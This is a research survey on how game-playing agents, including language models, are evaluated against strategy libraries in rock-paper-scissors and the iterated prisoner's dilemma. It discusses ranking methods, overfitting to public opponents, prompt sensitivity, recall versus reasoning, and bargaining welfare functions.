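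The benchmark measures the average return over the 43 programs and the largest loss to any one of them. The aggregate score is the average return minus that loss. Weighting the two equally is a choice, and it changes the ranking a good deal. The program Halbot has the fourth-highest return, 212, but loses to one opponent by 176 and drops to 15th. A program that plays at random comes 17th of 43.

The table compares some of the programs with learning agents, including three that Google DeepMind researchers tested in 2026.

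| Player | Average return | Loss to worst opponent | Aggregate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greenberg | 288.2 | 3.6 | 284.5 |
| Iocaine Powder | 255.0 | 5.0 | 250.0 |
| PopRL | 258.0 | 11.0 | 247.0 |
| Biopic, the third-best program | 196.4 | 36.7 | 159.7 |
| Chinchilla 70B, a language model | 201.0 | 45.8 | 155.2 |
| Regret minimiser | 164.8 | 16.3 | 148.5 |
| Gemma 3 27B, a language model (2026) | 193.2 | 67.2 | 126.0 |
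| Code written by Gemini 2.5 Pro (2026) | 159.8 | 37.7 | 122.1 |
| Random play | 0.2 | 1.2 | −1.0 |
| Q-learning with ten rounds of memory | −0.5 | 8.6 | −9.1 |
| Neural networks trained by PSRO (2026) | −108.9 | 423.2 | −532.1 |
| Always rock | −610.1 | 1,000 | −1,610.1 |

PopRL, the benchmark's own method, trains a neural network partly against the 43 programs and partly against a copy of itself, to guard against becoming exploitable. The network also learns to identify which opponent it is facing. PopRL nearly matches Iocaine Powder, but it was trained against every program in the test.

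The regret minimiser never trained against the programs. During a match, it shifts towards whichever of its options would have scored best so far. The options are the three moves and six simple rules, such as playing whatever beats the opponent's last move. The language models receive the history of the match and predict the opponent's next move, and the agent plays the move that beats it.

Q-learning estimates the value of each move in each situation. With ten rounds of memory there are about 3.5 billion situations, and the agent trained for at most a billion throws, so it probably ended up playing almost at random. Its scores are consistent with this. Lanctot and colleagues report its aggregate score as 8.10, but their formula gives −9.1.

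Those scores also show why it matters to run many matches. A random player's true worst loss is zero, yet the same experiment measured it as 9.3. One match of random play has a standard deviation of about 26 points, so an average over 50 matches still has a standard error of nearly 4. The largest of 43 such averages will typically be around 8 by chance. Differences of a few points in the third column of the table therefore mean little unless the experimenters ran a great many matches.

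A network trained and tested on all 43 programs reached an average return of 220. When Lanctot and colleagues trained it on 33 programs and tested it on the other 10, it averaged between 120 and 130 over 50 different splits. Rewarding it for identifying its opponent added 11 to 16 points. Nearly half the original score therefore depended on having trained against the same opponents. On unfamiliar opponents, the network did worse than the regret minimiser, which had not trained against any of them.

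In a separate experiment, some learning did carry over. A network trained on games among 30 of the programs predicted moves correctly 69 per cent of the time in those games and 56 per cent of the time in games among the other programs, where guessing would give 33 per cent.

In *Code-Space Response Oracles*, Hennes, Li and colleagues (2026) had a language model write complete playing programs. At each step, the method finds an equilibrium mix of the programs written so far, shows the model some of them, and asks for a new program that beats the mix. The new program joins the set, and the process repeats 20 times. PSRO, the older version of this procedure, uses neural networks instead of code and did very badly here.

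The best program from all their experiments had an average return of 238, which would have placed it between second and third on that measure. It runs 32 predictors at once and gives much more weight to those that have recently been right, a design that closely resembles Iocaine Powder's. When the language model had no information about its opponents, its programs still averaged 135, but they lost to one opponent by 614, which the average alone does not show. As of these results, no learning agent had overtaken the two winners from about 2000.

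The same study used only three test opponents for a small poker game: an equilibrium player, a simple program that always calls, and another that folds whenever it can. The best generated programs averaged 49 points, compared with 40 for the equilibrium strategy, but lost 4 points to the equilibrium player. Because two of the three opponents are so weak, the test mostly measures how well an agent exploits weak opponents.

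### Learning algorithms and unfamiliar partners

Zawadzki and colleagues built a shared platform called MALT for two-player repeated games with any number of moves and any payoffs. Its opponents are learning algorithms. Fictitious play, for example, counts the opponent's past moves and plays the best reply to those frequencies. AWESOME checks whether the opponent is playing a particular equilibrium and, if so, plays its own part in it. Gradient methods gradually raise the probability of moves with high payoffs. MALT gives every algorithm the information it needs, including the payoffs, so that algorithms with different requirements can compete.

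The study mainly measured average reward. It also recorded regret (how much better a player would have done, in hindsight, with a different choice), the gap to the score a player can guarantee itself, and how close play came to an equilibrium. Q-learning, which treats the opponent as part of an unpredictable environment, earned more than many newer and more complicated algorithms.

This looks like the opposite of the result in rock-paper-scissors, where Q-learning did badly after training beforehand against a copy of itself. Here it learned from the opponent it was playing. A comparison of learning algorithms needs to specify whether they train beforehand against copies of themselves or learn from the opponents they are tested on.

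*Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2022) applies held-out testing to groups of agents in more than 50 simulated worlds, many with mixed incentives, such as shared resources that players can overuse. Designers may train their agents in a world for as long as they like. Each test then places the agents in one of more than 250 scenarios, among a background population of players they have never met. Agapiou and colleagues warn that without such tests, researchers can mistake agents' adaptation to one another for progress.

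The score is the average return of the agents under test, excluding the background players. The designers rejected the total return of all players because it is always zero in a zero-sum game. They suggest also recording the background players' returns, since an agent can score well by harming them.

Scenarios come in two kinds. In resident mode, the tested agents are the majority, and the scenario tests whether their behavior holds up among a few unfamiliar agents. In visitor mode, they are the minority and have to adapt to what the others already do. An IPD tournament has no direct equivalent because each match has only two players, but the Moran process on the library's strategies measures something similar. In that process, TF1, a strategy that uses a handshake, was excellent as a resident but ordinary as a newcomer.

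### When the set contains copies

Adding copies of one opponent can change a ranking, as a second Always Cooperate did in the small IPD field. The table shows the scores of three rock-paper-scissors programs that each always throw the same move. Each match lasts 1,000 throws, and the scores include each program's match against itself.

| Program | vs Rock | vs Paper | vs Scissors | Average | Average with a second copy of Scissors |
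|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 0 | −1,000 | 1,000 | 0 | 250 |
| Paper | 1,000 | 0 | −1,000 | 0 | −250 |
| Scissors | −1,000 | 1,000 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Rock now leads, though no player has improved. *Re-evaluating Evaluation* (Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues, 2018) uses the same kind of cycle to introduce a remedy called Nash averaging. The method is based on a second game, in which two people each choose a program from the set and the two programs play each other. An equilibrium of that game is a mix of programs that no single program beats on average. If there are several such mixes, the method uses the one that spreads its weight most evenly. It then scores each program by its average result against that mix.

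When the programs are Rock, Paper and Scissors, the mix gives each a weight of 1/3. If a second copy of Scissors is added, Rock and Paper keep 1/3 each and the two copies of Scissors get 1/6 each. Every program scores zero in both cases. Balduzzi and colleagues prove that adding exact copies never changes the ratings.

They also applied a version of the method to 20 players, including a human baseline, on 54 Atari games. The human tied with the best AI agents. They concluded that the AI agents had appeared superhuman on average because the collection included too many games that suited them.

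Nash averaging has a serious drawback for a set of deliberately flawed opponents, because it does not reward exploiting them, which is what the benchmark is meant to measure. In a zero-sum game, no program can average more than zero against the equilibrium mix. A random player in rock-paper-scissors averages exactly zero against every opponent, so it always ties for first place if it is in the set.

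*Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) makes the related criticism that the ratings may rest on just a few tasks even when there is plenty of data, and that the user cannot give important tasks more weight. It proposes treating each task or opponent as a voter that ranks the agents. Voting methods can also ignore copies, but they discard the size of the differences between agents. Balduzzi and colleagues acknowledge that their method takes control away from the user and that a small change in the data can make the equilibrium weights jump.

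Nash averaging also requires a zero-sum game, so it would fit the IPD only if strategies were scored by matches won, the measure Axelrod rejected, instead of by points. *Deviation Ratings* (Marris, Liu and colleagues, 2025) removes this restriction. Its method starts from a coarse correlated equilibrium, a probability distribution over combinations of strategies, one per player, in which no player would gain on average by committing in advance to a single strategy. A strategy's rating is the average gain from switching to it, which is never above zero. Many equilibria qualify, so the method chooses one in which the largest gain is as low as possible, fixes the ratings of the strategies at that level, and repeats for the rest.

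Marris and colleagues tested this on a variant of rock-paper-scissors with players drawn at random from many mixtures of the three moves. When most of the players leaned towards paper, the plain average ranked scissors first, but their method still rated the three moves equally. On a set of 18 language-model tasks, four models tied for first because each was particularly good at something. Ties like these are typical of the approach, and though accurate, they don't help much when someone has to pick one model.

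Real libraries mostly contain families of similar strategies rather than exact copies, and the guarantee no longer holds for these. *Re-evaluating Open-ended Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that, in the comparable case of repeated prompts, adding redundant prompts chosen to hurt the top model lowered its rank under Elo, the rating system from chess, but left equilibrium ratings unchanged. Adding near-copies shifted the equilibrium ratings only gradually.

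A cruder fix may be enough for an IPD test. The experimenter can average an agent's scores within each family of opponents, then average the family scores. This requires deciding which opponents form a family, but weak opponents still count toward the final score.

### Changing the payoffs

Tests against a fixed set of opponents usually keep the payoffs fixed too. Kejriwal, Thomas and Li (2026) varied them in *Characterizing Robustness of Strategies to Novelty in Zero-Sum Open Worlds*. They ran 100-round matches with 30 strategies from Axelrod-Python under a baseline (T = 10, R = 6, P = 1, S = 0) and 20 altered sets of payoffs. They scored each strategy by its performance relative to each opponent, with one half meaning an even result.

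The scores of Always Cooperate and Always Defect varied most with the payoffs, from about 0.35 to 0.65, while those of Tit For Tat and its variants hardly changed. Scores changed significantly for 28 of the 30 strategies. Multiplying all payoffs by 100 had no effect, as expected, and making cooperation the dominant move favored the cooperative strategies.

The study's title describes the games as zero-sum, but the IPD is not. The study also measures relative score, which makes Tit For Tat look steadier than it is. Tit For Tat always finishes close to even with its opponent, so its relative score can hardly change, whatever the payoffs. Relative score also misses important changes. One altered set of payoffs has T = 1,000, R = 60, P = 6 and S = 0. Two players who take turns exploiting each other would then average 500 points each per round, compared with 60 for steady cooperation, yet the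 study finds that this change had minimal impact.

Only three of the 20 payoff sets keep T > R > P > S, so most of the experiment covers games other than the prisoner's dilemma. It still shows that a strategy's ranking depends on the payoffs. It doesn't test whether an agent can adjust to new payoffs, and most of the library's strategies don't use the payoffs at all. A useful version of the test would give the agent the payoffs, change them between matches, and score it by the points it earns.

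### Opponents that learn

The programs in a library respond to an agent's moves, but their rules stay the same from one match to the next. A match against Tit For Tat can show whether an agent manages to cooperate with a reciprocator, but not whether it would teach another learner to cooperate or to give in.

The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Cooperative Agents*, part of an online course, uses the two concert-goers to explain the difference between learning and fixed opponents. Suppose the friend who prefers Stravinsky always goes to Stravinsky, and the other learns from experience. The learner never gets anything from choosing Bach, so it settles on Stravinsky, and the stubborn friend then gets 2 every time. Choosing one's behaviour for its effect on what the opponent learns is called opponent shaping. Against a fixed program that always goes to Bach, the same stubbornness always earns 0,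 and the best reply is to go to Bach and get 1. An agent that successfully shapes learners in this way would therefore score poorly in a test made up of such fixed programs.

LOLA, short for Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness, is the best-known method. Jakob Foerster and colleagues published it in 2018. Let *a* and *b* stand for the two players' adjustable numbers, and let *V*₁(*a*, *b*) be the first player's expected score. An ordinary learner changes *a* to raise *V*₁(*a*, *b*), as if *b* would stay where it is. A LOLA learner changes *a* to raise

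*V*₁(*a*, *b* + Δ*b*),

where Δ*b* is the step the opponent is about to take to improve its own score. That step depends on *a*, so the learner can steer it. In the IPD, two ordinary learners usually end up defecting, while two LOLA learners found their way to Tit For Tat and cooperated. Against a program from a library, Δ*b* is zero, and LOLA is just an ordinary learner.

An organiser can get round this by entering learning algorithms as opponents, as MALT does. These are also programs, so the organiser can fix their code and settings. But the settings then matter a great deal, as *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games* (Wolfe and Plotkin, 2026) shows for whole populations of learners.

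In their model, a player cooperates with probability *p* after the other has cooperated and with probability *q* after the other has defected. Cooperating costs the player *c* and gives the other a benefit *b*. Let *x*₁ and *x*₂ be the two players' long-run cooperation rates. The second player's rate is *q*₂ + *r*₂*x*₁, where *r*₂ = *p*₂ − *q*₂ measures how strongly that player reciprocates. The first player's average score is therefore

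*bx*₂ − *cx*₁ = *bq*₂ + (*br*₂ − *c*)*x*₁.

Each learner repeatedly takes a small step in whichever direction most improves its average score against everyone. Cooperating more raises its score only if *r*₂ is greater than *c*/*b*.

Wolfe and Plotkin simulated 2,500 such learners with *c*/*b* = 1/2. When all had the same learning rate, 0.2, they ended up always defecting. When the rates varied between 0.01 and 0.39, with the same average, the population settled on generous tit for tat, which forgives about half of all defections and gets nearly the maximum payoff. Forgiveness collapsed at first in both cases. But when the rates varied, the slow learners that started out strongly reciprocal had changed little by then, and there were enough of them that the rest did better by cooperating.

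After random disturbances, populations with varied rates recovered cooperation in all 500 simulations, while those with equal rates never did. A little random noise in the learning steps also led equal-rate populations to cooperate, though it didn't help an isolated pair.

A test against one learner with one learning rate could be badly misleading. The organiser would need to test several learning algorithms at a range of learning rates and, ideally, in groups as well as pairs. This experiment would be far larger than a round robin against fixed programs and harder to repeat exactly.

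### Memorising a public library

Anyone can download the opponents in a public library, train an agent on all of them and report its score against those same opponents. Glynatsi and colleagues' tournaments among randomly chosen strategies showed how much the success of the trained IPD strategies depends on conditions like those they trained in. An agent with enough memory could even recognise each opponent from its first few moves and then play a stored reply.

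An agent can easily raise its score on the rock-paper-scissors set by memorizing moves. One program plays the digits of pi, and another plays a sequence made from the text of the competition rules. An agent that had memorized the first sequence would win all 1,000 throws against that program. The largest Chinchilla model won by only 9, so memorizing that sequence would add 23 points to its average over the 43 programs. A language model's training data may also have included descriptions of famous strategies.

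Agapiou and colleagues rely on researchers not to train on Melting Pot's test scenarios, and place almost no other limits on training. Keeping the opponents secret would be a stronger safeguard, but outsiders couldn't check their code, which is one of the main benefits of a shared library. An organiser can instead generate new opponents at random, as Su and colleagues did, but random strategies tend to reward defection.

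Competitions offer a compromise between keeping the opponents secret and publishing them. The organiser collects new programs in secret, runs the test once, and then publishes everything. Axelrod's second tournament worked more or less this way. Later agents can train on the published programs, so the organiser has to find people to write new ones for each test.

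## Language models as players

A language model is a program trained on a large amount of text to predict how a text continues. It can play the IPD without being trained specifically to play it, because the organiser can describe the game in words and ask for a move. But its training text almost certainly includes accounts of Tit For Tat and Axelrod's tournaments, so a good score may come from recalling those accounts rather than from reasoning about the game.

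### How a model makes a move

Before each round, the tournament program sends the model a prompt containing the rules, the four payoffs, the moves so far and whatever the organiser discloses about the length of the match. The prompt is the model's only record of earlier rounds. The model replies in text, and the program records the C or D in the reply as the model's move.

A model's replies usually involve some chance, which a setting called temperature controls. A model with a given prompt and settings is therefore a strategy in the usual sense, and changing the prompt makes it a different strategy.

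The organiser can also ask the model for a reason before each move, which no program in 1980 could give. Every move takes a separate request, so large tournaments are expensive. One repetition of the library's tournament of 176 strategies takes about six million moves, far more than most experiments with language models collect.

### Classic strategies beside models from three companies

*Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (Payne and Alloui-Cros, July 2025) reported the first evolutionary tournaments to mix language models with classic strategies. The ten classic strategies were Tit For Tat, Generous Tit For Tat, Suspicious Tit For Tat, Grim, Win-Stay Lose-Shift, Prober, Gradual, Alternator, Random and Bayesian. Bayesian estimates whether its opponent is Tit For Tat, Grim, Always Cooperate or Always Defect, and plays the best reply to the most likely of the four.

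They also entered one model from OpenAI and one from Google in each tournament. Two tournaments used the older GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Flash, and four used GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Each tournament started with two copies of every entrant, for a total of 24 players. The prompt included the chance that the match would end after each round (10, 25 or 75 per cent), and no match went beyond 30 rounds.

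Each tournament had five phases. After each phase, the program multiplied each entrant's number of copies by the square of its average score divided by the mean score of all entrants. It then rounded the numbers and adjusted the total back to 24. The table shows the newer models in the fifth phase.

| Chance of ending | Gemini 2.5 Flash: copies | Cooperation rate | GPT-4o mini: copies | Cooperation rate | Most copies |
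|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2 | 85.2% | 3 | 87.6% | Bayesian (7) |
| 10%, with Random put back each phase | 3 | 84.4% | 2 | 87.3% | Bayesian and Generous Tit For Tat (4 each) |
| 25% | 2 | 76.8% | 2 | 87.1% | Nobody gained or lost a copy |
| 75% | 16 | 2.2% | 0 | 95.7% | Gemini 2.5 Flash (16) |

Payne and Alloui-Cros stress that the models almost always survived, but survival was easy. Before the final adjustment, an entrant with two copies loses one only if it scores about 13 per cent below the mean. Even Random kept both its copies when matches had a 25 per cent chance of ending after each round. The models ranked between fourth and ninth of twelve by average score in all six tournaments. Each tournament ran only once.

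The tournament with a 75 per cent chance of ending after each round is the most informative. That chance is too high for even Grim's threat to make cooperation worthwhile, and three matches in four last a single round. GPT-4o mini kept cooperating and had died out by the third phase. The only survivor besides Gemini was Suspicious Tit For Tat, the one classic strategy that always opens with a defection. Always Defect would have done about as well as Gemini here, but Gemini had cooperated in 85 per cent of its moves when the prompt gave the chance of ending as 10 per cent.

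A seventh tournament included four copies each of GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude 3 Haiku, Bayesian and Random. Gemini and Bayesian finished with six copies each, Claude with five, GPT-4o mini with three and Random with none. Payne and Alloui-Cros calculated how often each player cooperated after each outcome of the previous round. The table lists the player's own move first in each outcome, and its last two rows give the classic rules for comparison.

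| Player | After CC | After CD | After DC | After DD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.99 | 0.63 | 0.65 | 0.40 |
| GPT-4o mini | 1.00 | 0.47 | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.99 | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.15 |
| Tit For Tat | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Grim | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

All three models almost always cooperated while cooperation lasted, but they differed in how readily they returned to it after it broke down. Gemini's numbers are much closer to Grim's than to Tit For Tat's. These numbers combine games against all opponents, so some of Gemini's apparent severity may be good play against Random.

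### Language models against the library's strategies

*Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* (Singh, Radhakrishna and Gulwani, September 2025) used 240 strategies, roughly the whole Axelrod-Python collection. Matches either lasted 50 rounds or had a 5 per cent chance of ending after each round, and every pairing ran with 20 different seeds. The payoffs were Axelrod's, and the prompt began by telling the model that it was playing an iterated prisoner's dilemma.

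Singh and colleagues conclude that language models do as well as the best classic strategies, and sometimes better. They report an average advantage of "12.6 wins per round", a unit they don't explain. If it counts matches won, it is weak evidence about points scored. They also describe the models as nice, quick to retaliate and generous.

The main text doesn't name the models or rank them among the 240 strategies. In a follow-up, ten people and the best model faced opponents that switched strategy mid-match. According to the introduction, the model adapted more slowly than the people, but in the results table it recovered in 3.7 rounds and they took 5.4. The table also lists the model's payoff against fixed opponents as 4.25 and its cooperation rate as 81.4 per cent. Under the game's payoffs, a player who cooperates that often can average at most 3.37 points a round (0.814 × 3 + 0.186 ×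 5), so either the two figures cover different things or one of them is wrong. The claim that language models match the library's best strategies needs a better test.

### Twenty-five models in 2026

*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, April 2026) tested 25 models from seven developers on 38 games. Ten of the games were cooperation games, including four versions of the prisoner's dilemma. The prompts replaced "cooperate" and "defect" with pairs of letters such as J and F, in random order. They also gave the number of rounds, ten in most games, so a player could reason backwards from the end.

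Cooperation rates ranged from 1.5 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-5 Nano to 71.5 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The table shows how some of the models responded to the opponent's last move and what they did in round 10.

| Model | Cooperated after cooperation | Cooperated after defection | Cooperated in round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 92.8% | 4.5% | 56.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 91.7% | 4.1% | 58.9% |
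| Gemini 3 Pro | 77.5% | 2.8% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 62.8% | 0.4% | 0% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 2.1% | 1.0% | under 2.7% |

Affonso classes the Claude models as close to Tit For Tat and the Gemini models as grudge-holders like Grim, because the Gemini models forgive even less. The second column can't distinguish those two rules, since neither ever cooperates straight after a defection. The first column is better evidence, because Grim keeps defecting when the opponent returns to cooperation. The Gemini models did cooperate less often after the opponent cooperated, although their defections in round 10 also lower that figure.

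The models differ in the last column. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated in more than 54 per cent of its moves through round 9 and then never in round 10, as a player would if it knew that nobody could retaliate. Affonso suggests that the Claude models may value cooperation for its own sake. A simpler explanation is that they ignored the round number, as Tit For Tat does, and kept copying opponents that were still cooperating.

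The range from 1.5 to 71.5 per cent is partly due to the design. The nine leading models, including Opus 4.6, played only fixed strategies, once per pairing. GPT-5 Nano and fifteen other models, most of them cheaper, played both the fixed strategies and one another. Results from different experiments are even harder to compare. GPT-4o mini cooperated in 50 per cent of moves here and 88 per cent in Payne and Alloui-Cros's tournament with a 10 per cent chance of ending after each round. Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated in 29 per cent here and 85 per cent there.

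The figures also do not hold for later models. OpenAI's small models fell from 50 per cent (GPT-4o mini) to 1.5 per cent (GPT-5 Nano), while Google's Flash models rose from 8 per cent (Gemini 2.0) to 57 per cent (Gemini 3).

### Models that write strategies

A model can also write a whole strategy before the match starts, as Axelrod's entrants did. The result is an ordinary program, which people can read in advance and run a million times with very little computation. This also avoids a weakness of move-by-move play. *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate* (Willis, Du and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier findings that models fail to detect simple patterns in a list of moves, such as an opponent copying the model's moves.

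Willis and colleagues asked ChatGPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to describe strategies in plain language, 25 for each of three attitudes (aggressive, cooperative and neutral). ChatGPT-4o turned the descriptions into Python programs, which played 1,000-round matches in Axelrod-Python. The cooperative and neutral programs were mostly variations on Tit For Tat and did well against 11 strategies written by people, while the aggressive ones did poorly. Many of Claude's programs compared their running score with the opponent's, a form of envy that Axelrod had advised players to avoid.

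*Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (Zúñiga Bolívar, 2026) repeated the experiment in May 2026 with four newer models. It simulated a Moran process with twelve players 500 times per condition. For every match, each player drew a new program from its attitude's set. The table shows how often the aggressive attitude took over without noise. In the "plain" columns, the prompt described the game openly. In the "story" columns, the model first wrote a plan for a situation such as a trade negotiation, then adapted it to the game.

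| Model | 4 aggressive of 12: plain | 4 of 12: story | 8 aggressive of 12: plain | 8 of 12: story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2% | 5% | 12% | 32% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2% | 24% | 24% | 65% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14% | 19% | 36% | 60% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 2% | 12% | 22% | 46% |
| Expected by chance | 33% | 33% | 67% | 67% |

Aggression did worse than chance in every case, for the same reason that Always Defect came last in the small round robin. GPT-5.4 Mini's aggressive programs, written from the plain prompt, cooperated in under 3 per cent of rounds against every attitude. They earned 1.08 points a round from its cooperative programs, barely more than they would have earned from mutual defection, while the cooperative programs earned 3.00 from one another. Asking a model to criticise and rewrite its strategies usually made the aggressive ones more effective. Noise also helped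 aggression, which took over in 14 to 40 per cent of runs from an even start when each move had a 10 per cent chance of being flipped.

Larger groups can reverse the result. In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis and Leibo, 2026), three models wrote strategies for other social dilemmas, such as sharing a common resource. When players copied whoever earned the most, selfish strategies came to dominate the larger groups.

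*Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025) lets each program read its opponent's source code during the match. Axelrod-Python classes the Geller strategy as a cheater for doing this, but here the rules allow it.

### Small changes to the prompt

Prompts for these experiments often include a persona, a short description of the character the model should play. In *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (October 2026), Ye, Cao and colleagues kept the persona the same and changed only how they presented it. Two copies of GPT-5.2 playing ten rounds cooperated 98.2 per cent of the time with a plain version of the persona and 23.0 per cent with a descriptive one.

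Cooperation varied across the three formats by up to 78 points for Claude Haiku 4.5, 36 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 8 for DeepSeek V3.2. Describing the game in terms of morality or risk shifted cooperation by at most 19 points, and changing the format of the history shifted it by at most 14.

Testing a model against a fixed set of opponents can hide much of its sensitivity to persona. Against Tit For Tat, Random, Always Cooperate and Always Defect, the same change of persona moved GPT-5.2's cooperation by an average of 27 points, compared with 75 against its own copy. Two copies can lower each other's cooperation because each responds to the other's extra defections, whereas Tit For Tat is the only fixed opponent that responds to the model's moves. Claude and Gemini showed the same pattern, but DeepSeek was slightly less sensitive against its copy than against the fixed opponents.

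Prompt changes that add no information about the game can still change how much a model cooperates. Bin Tareaf (2026), in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, found that listing the two actions in the opposite order reduced cooperation by 58 points for Qwen3-14B and 40 for Llama 3.1, both small models that anyone can download. Asking Qwen3-8B to reason step by step before moving reduced its cooperation by 99 points.

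These findings weaken every result from a single prompt. Singh and colleagues tried several prompts and kept the one that gave the most consistent play, which hides the variation between prompts. A tournament could enter the same model under a dozen equivalent prompts and report the spread of its scores. None of the tournaments above did this for persona format or option order, although Affonso did randomise the order.

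### Recall or strategic reasoning

Payne and Alloui-Cros argue that their models reasoned about the game and did not merely repeat what they had read. They give three reasons. First, the matches involved random endings, random opponents and other language models, so the models could not have taken their moves from a memorised match. Second, models that had presumably read the same literature played differently. Third, the explanations the models gave for their moves were consistent with how they played.

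The first argument rules out memorised matches, but the models could still have memorised a rule such as Tit For Tat, which needs only the opponent's last move and works against new opponents. The second shows that the models differ, but two models could have learnt different lessons from the same books, or later training could have made one more trusting than the other.

On the third, Payne and Alloui-Cros had two other language models classify a tenth of the 31,949 stated reasons. Gemini mentioned how long the match might last in about 95 per cent of its reasons and OpenAI's models in about 76 per cent of theirs, which fits their behaviour when matches were short. In one case Gemini calculated that a match with a 75 per cent chance of ending after each round would last four rounds on average, and it cooperated. The correct average is 1.33 rounds; four would be correct if 75 per cent were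 the chance of continuing. The mistake suggests that the stated reason influenced the move. But in the same passage Gemini named Tit For Tat and praised it as nice, retaliatory and forgiving, which are Axelrod's terms.

A sensible reply to the opponent's last move does not show that a model has worked out which strategy it is playing against. *Nicer Than Humans* (2024) compares each model's moves with those that known strategies would have made against the same opponent, which is a good way to detect a stock rule. In some cases the rule is obvious, as with GPT-4, which simply played Grim according to the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026).

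Opponents whose pattern takes several rounds to see are a better test of whether a model is tracking the game. Gemini 2.5 Flash described Alternator's pattern correctly and defected against it, which is the best reply. GPT-4o mini once wrote that both players had always cooperated, and then cooperated, although its opponent, Random, had defected in the previous round. Showing a model more past rounds doesn't always change its play. In the prisoner's dilemma used in *The Memory Curse* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B scored the same 200 points whether it saw one past round or 80, although the paper argues that seeing more of the history erodes cooperation.

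Disguising the game is a more direct test of recall, but a complete disguise is hard to make. Affonso replaced the familiar words with neutral letters but kept the familiar payoffs. *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026) calls the moves Blue and Yellow and lowers the temptation payoff from 5 to 4, but it also instructs the model how to play by telling it to act as a human with limited ability to compute. Willis and colleagues found that even their story prompts produced strategies from game theory, so their models seem to have recognised the structure of the problem despite the story.

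The disguise did change the quality of the strategies in Zúñiga Bolívar's version. The cooperative programs that Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote from the plain prompt earned 3.00 points a round when they played one another, while those it wrote starting from a story earned 2.57. This fits the view that naming the game helps a model retrieve strategies that work, but the extra step of translating a plan into a program could also account for some of the loss.

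The best test of whether a model follows the payoffs is to change them so that the familiar answer becomes wrong. In August 2026, Bin Tareaf ran twelve models on the ordinary game, on versions with a new story or shifted numbers, and on a version in which cooperation was the better move in every round. A player who follows the payoffs has no reason to defect in that version, even in the final round. Qwen3-32B always cooperated in rounds 1 to 9 but defected in 32 per cent of final rounds. Three of the ten models he could assess showed this kind of last-round defection, which looks like a habit learnt from descriptions of the ordinary game.

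He found something similar in the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split 100 points and the other accepts or rejects. He gave responders 40 points for rejecting, so they should have turned down anything less. Qwen3-32B accepted offers of 33 and 37, much as people do when they get nothing for rejecting. Of the twelve models, only R1-Distill set its minimum acceptable offer correctly, and it was the only one with special training in reasoning. Bin Tareaf separately asked the models whether they could name each experiment, and their answers did not predict how they played.

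Recall and strategic reasoning are not exclusive. Axelrod's second set of entrants had also read about Tit For Tat, which didn't mean they couldn't reason. There is good evidence of recall in some small models, which apply a familiar rule where it doesn't fit. For larger models, the best evidence of strategic reasoning is that Gemini 2.5 Flash switched to defection when matches became short, although textbooks also recommend that. Bin Tareaf tested models small enough to run on one consumer graphics card, and Affonso planned to test larger models with cover stories and altered goals but did not do so at scale.

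## Why bargaining needs a different kind of library

A researcher can tell whether a language model's moves in the IPD are good, whatever produced them. The game has only two moves, and both players know all the payoffs. Everyone also agrees that success means both players cooperating, which earns each of them 3 points a round. So a contributor can write a strategy in a few lines, and a cooperation rate means the same thing in every study.

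In most negotiations, cooperation and defection are harder to tell apart than in the prisoner's dilemma. Two firms that could profit from a deal may see a dozen acceptable prices, and a firm that holds out for a better one hasn't clearly defected. The thesis *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence* (2022) makes the general point that when agents can share a gain in many ways, it is often unclear what counts as cooperation.

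### Several good outcomes

*Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov et al., 2021) defines a bargaining problem as a game with several efficient equilibria over which the players have opposed preferences. An outcome is efficient if no other outcome gives one player more without giving the other less. Both players want to reach an agreement, but they prefer different ones.

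The comparison covers three versions of a game in which two friends choose a concert. Each player picks B or S, and both get nothing if their choices differ. In each pair of payoffs, the first number is the first player's.

| Game | Both play B | Both play S |
|---|---|---|
| Pure coordination | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| Symmetric bargaining | 3, 2 | 2, 3 |
| Asymmetric bargaining | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

In the first game the players only have to match. In the second they prefer different outcomes, but they can average 2.5 each by tossing a coin that both can see. Any impartial rule, meaning one that ignores which player is which, selects the coin toss. In the third game the coin toss gives the first player an average of 3 and the second 1.5, and reasonable people could defend B, S or the coin toss.

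Nobody gains by betraying a partner in these games, because a player who switches away from a move both players have chosen scores less. Retaliation therefore has nothing to deter, and copying a partner's last move can do harm. If two players who both copy this way open with B and S, they swap moves every round and score nothing for the whole match.

### Welfare functions

A welfare function is a rule that scores joint outcomes. Suppose the players use a shared coin that lands on B with probability *p*. In the asymmetric game the first player then expects 2 + 2*p* and the second 2 − *p*. Four well-known rules choose as follows:

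| Rule | What it looks for | Best *p* | First player | Second player |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | The largest sum, 4 + *p* | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| Egalitarian | The largest smaller gain, 2 − *p* | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Nash | The largest product of gains, 4 + 2*p* − 2*p*² | 1/2 | 3 | 1.5 |
| Kalai-Smorodinsky | Equal fractions of each player's best possible gain | 1/2 | 3 | 1.5 |

The last rule picks the fair coin because 3 is three quarters of the first player's best payoff and 1.5 is three quarters of the second's.

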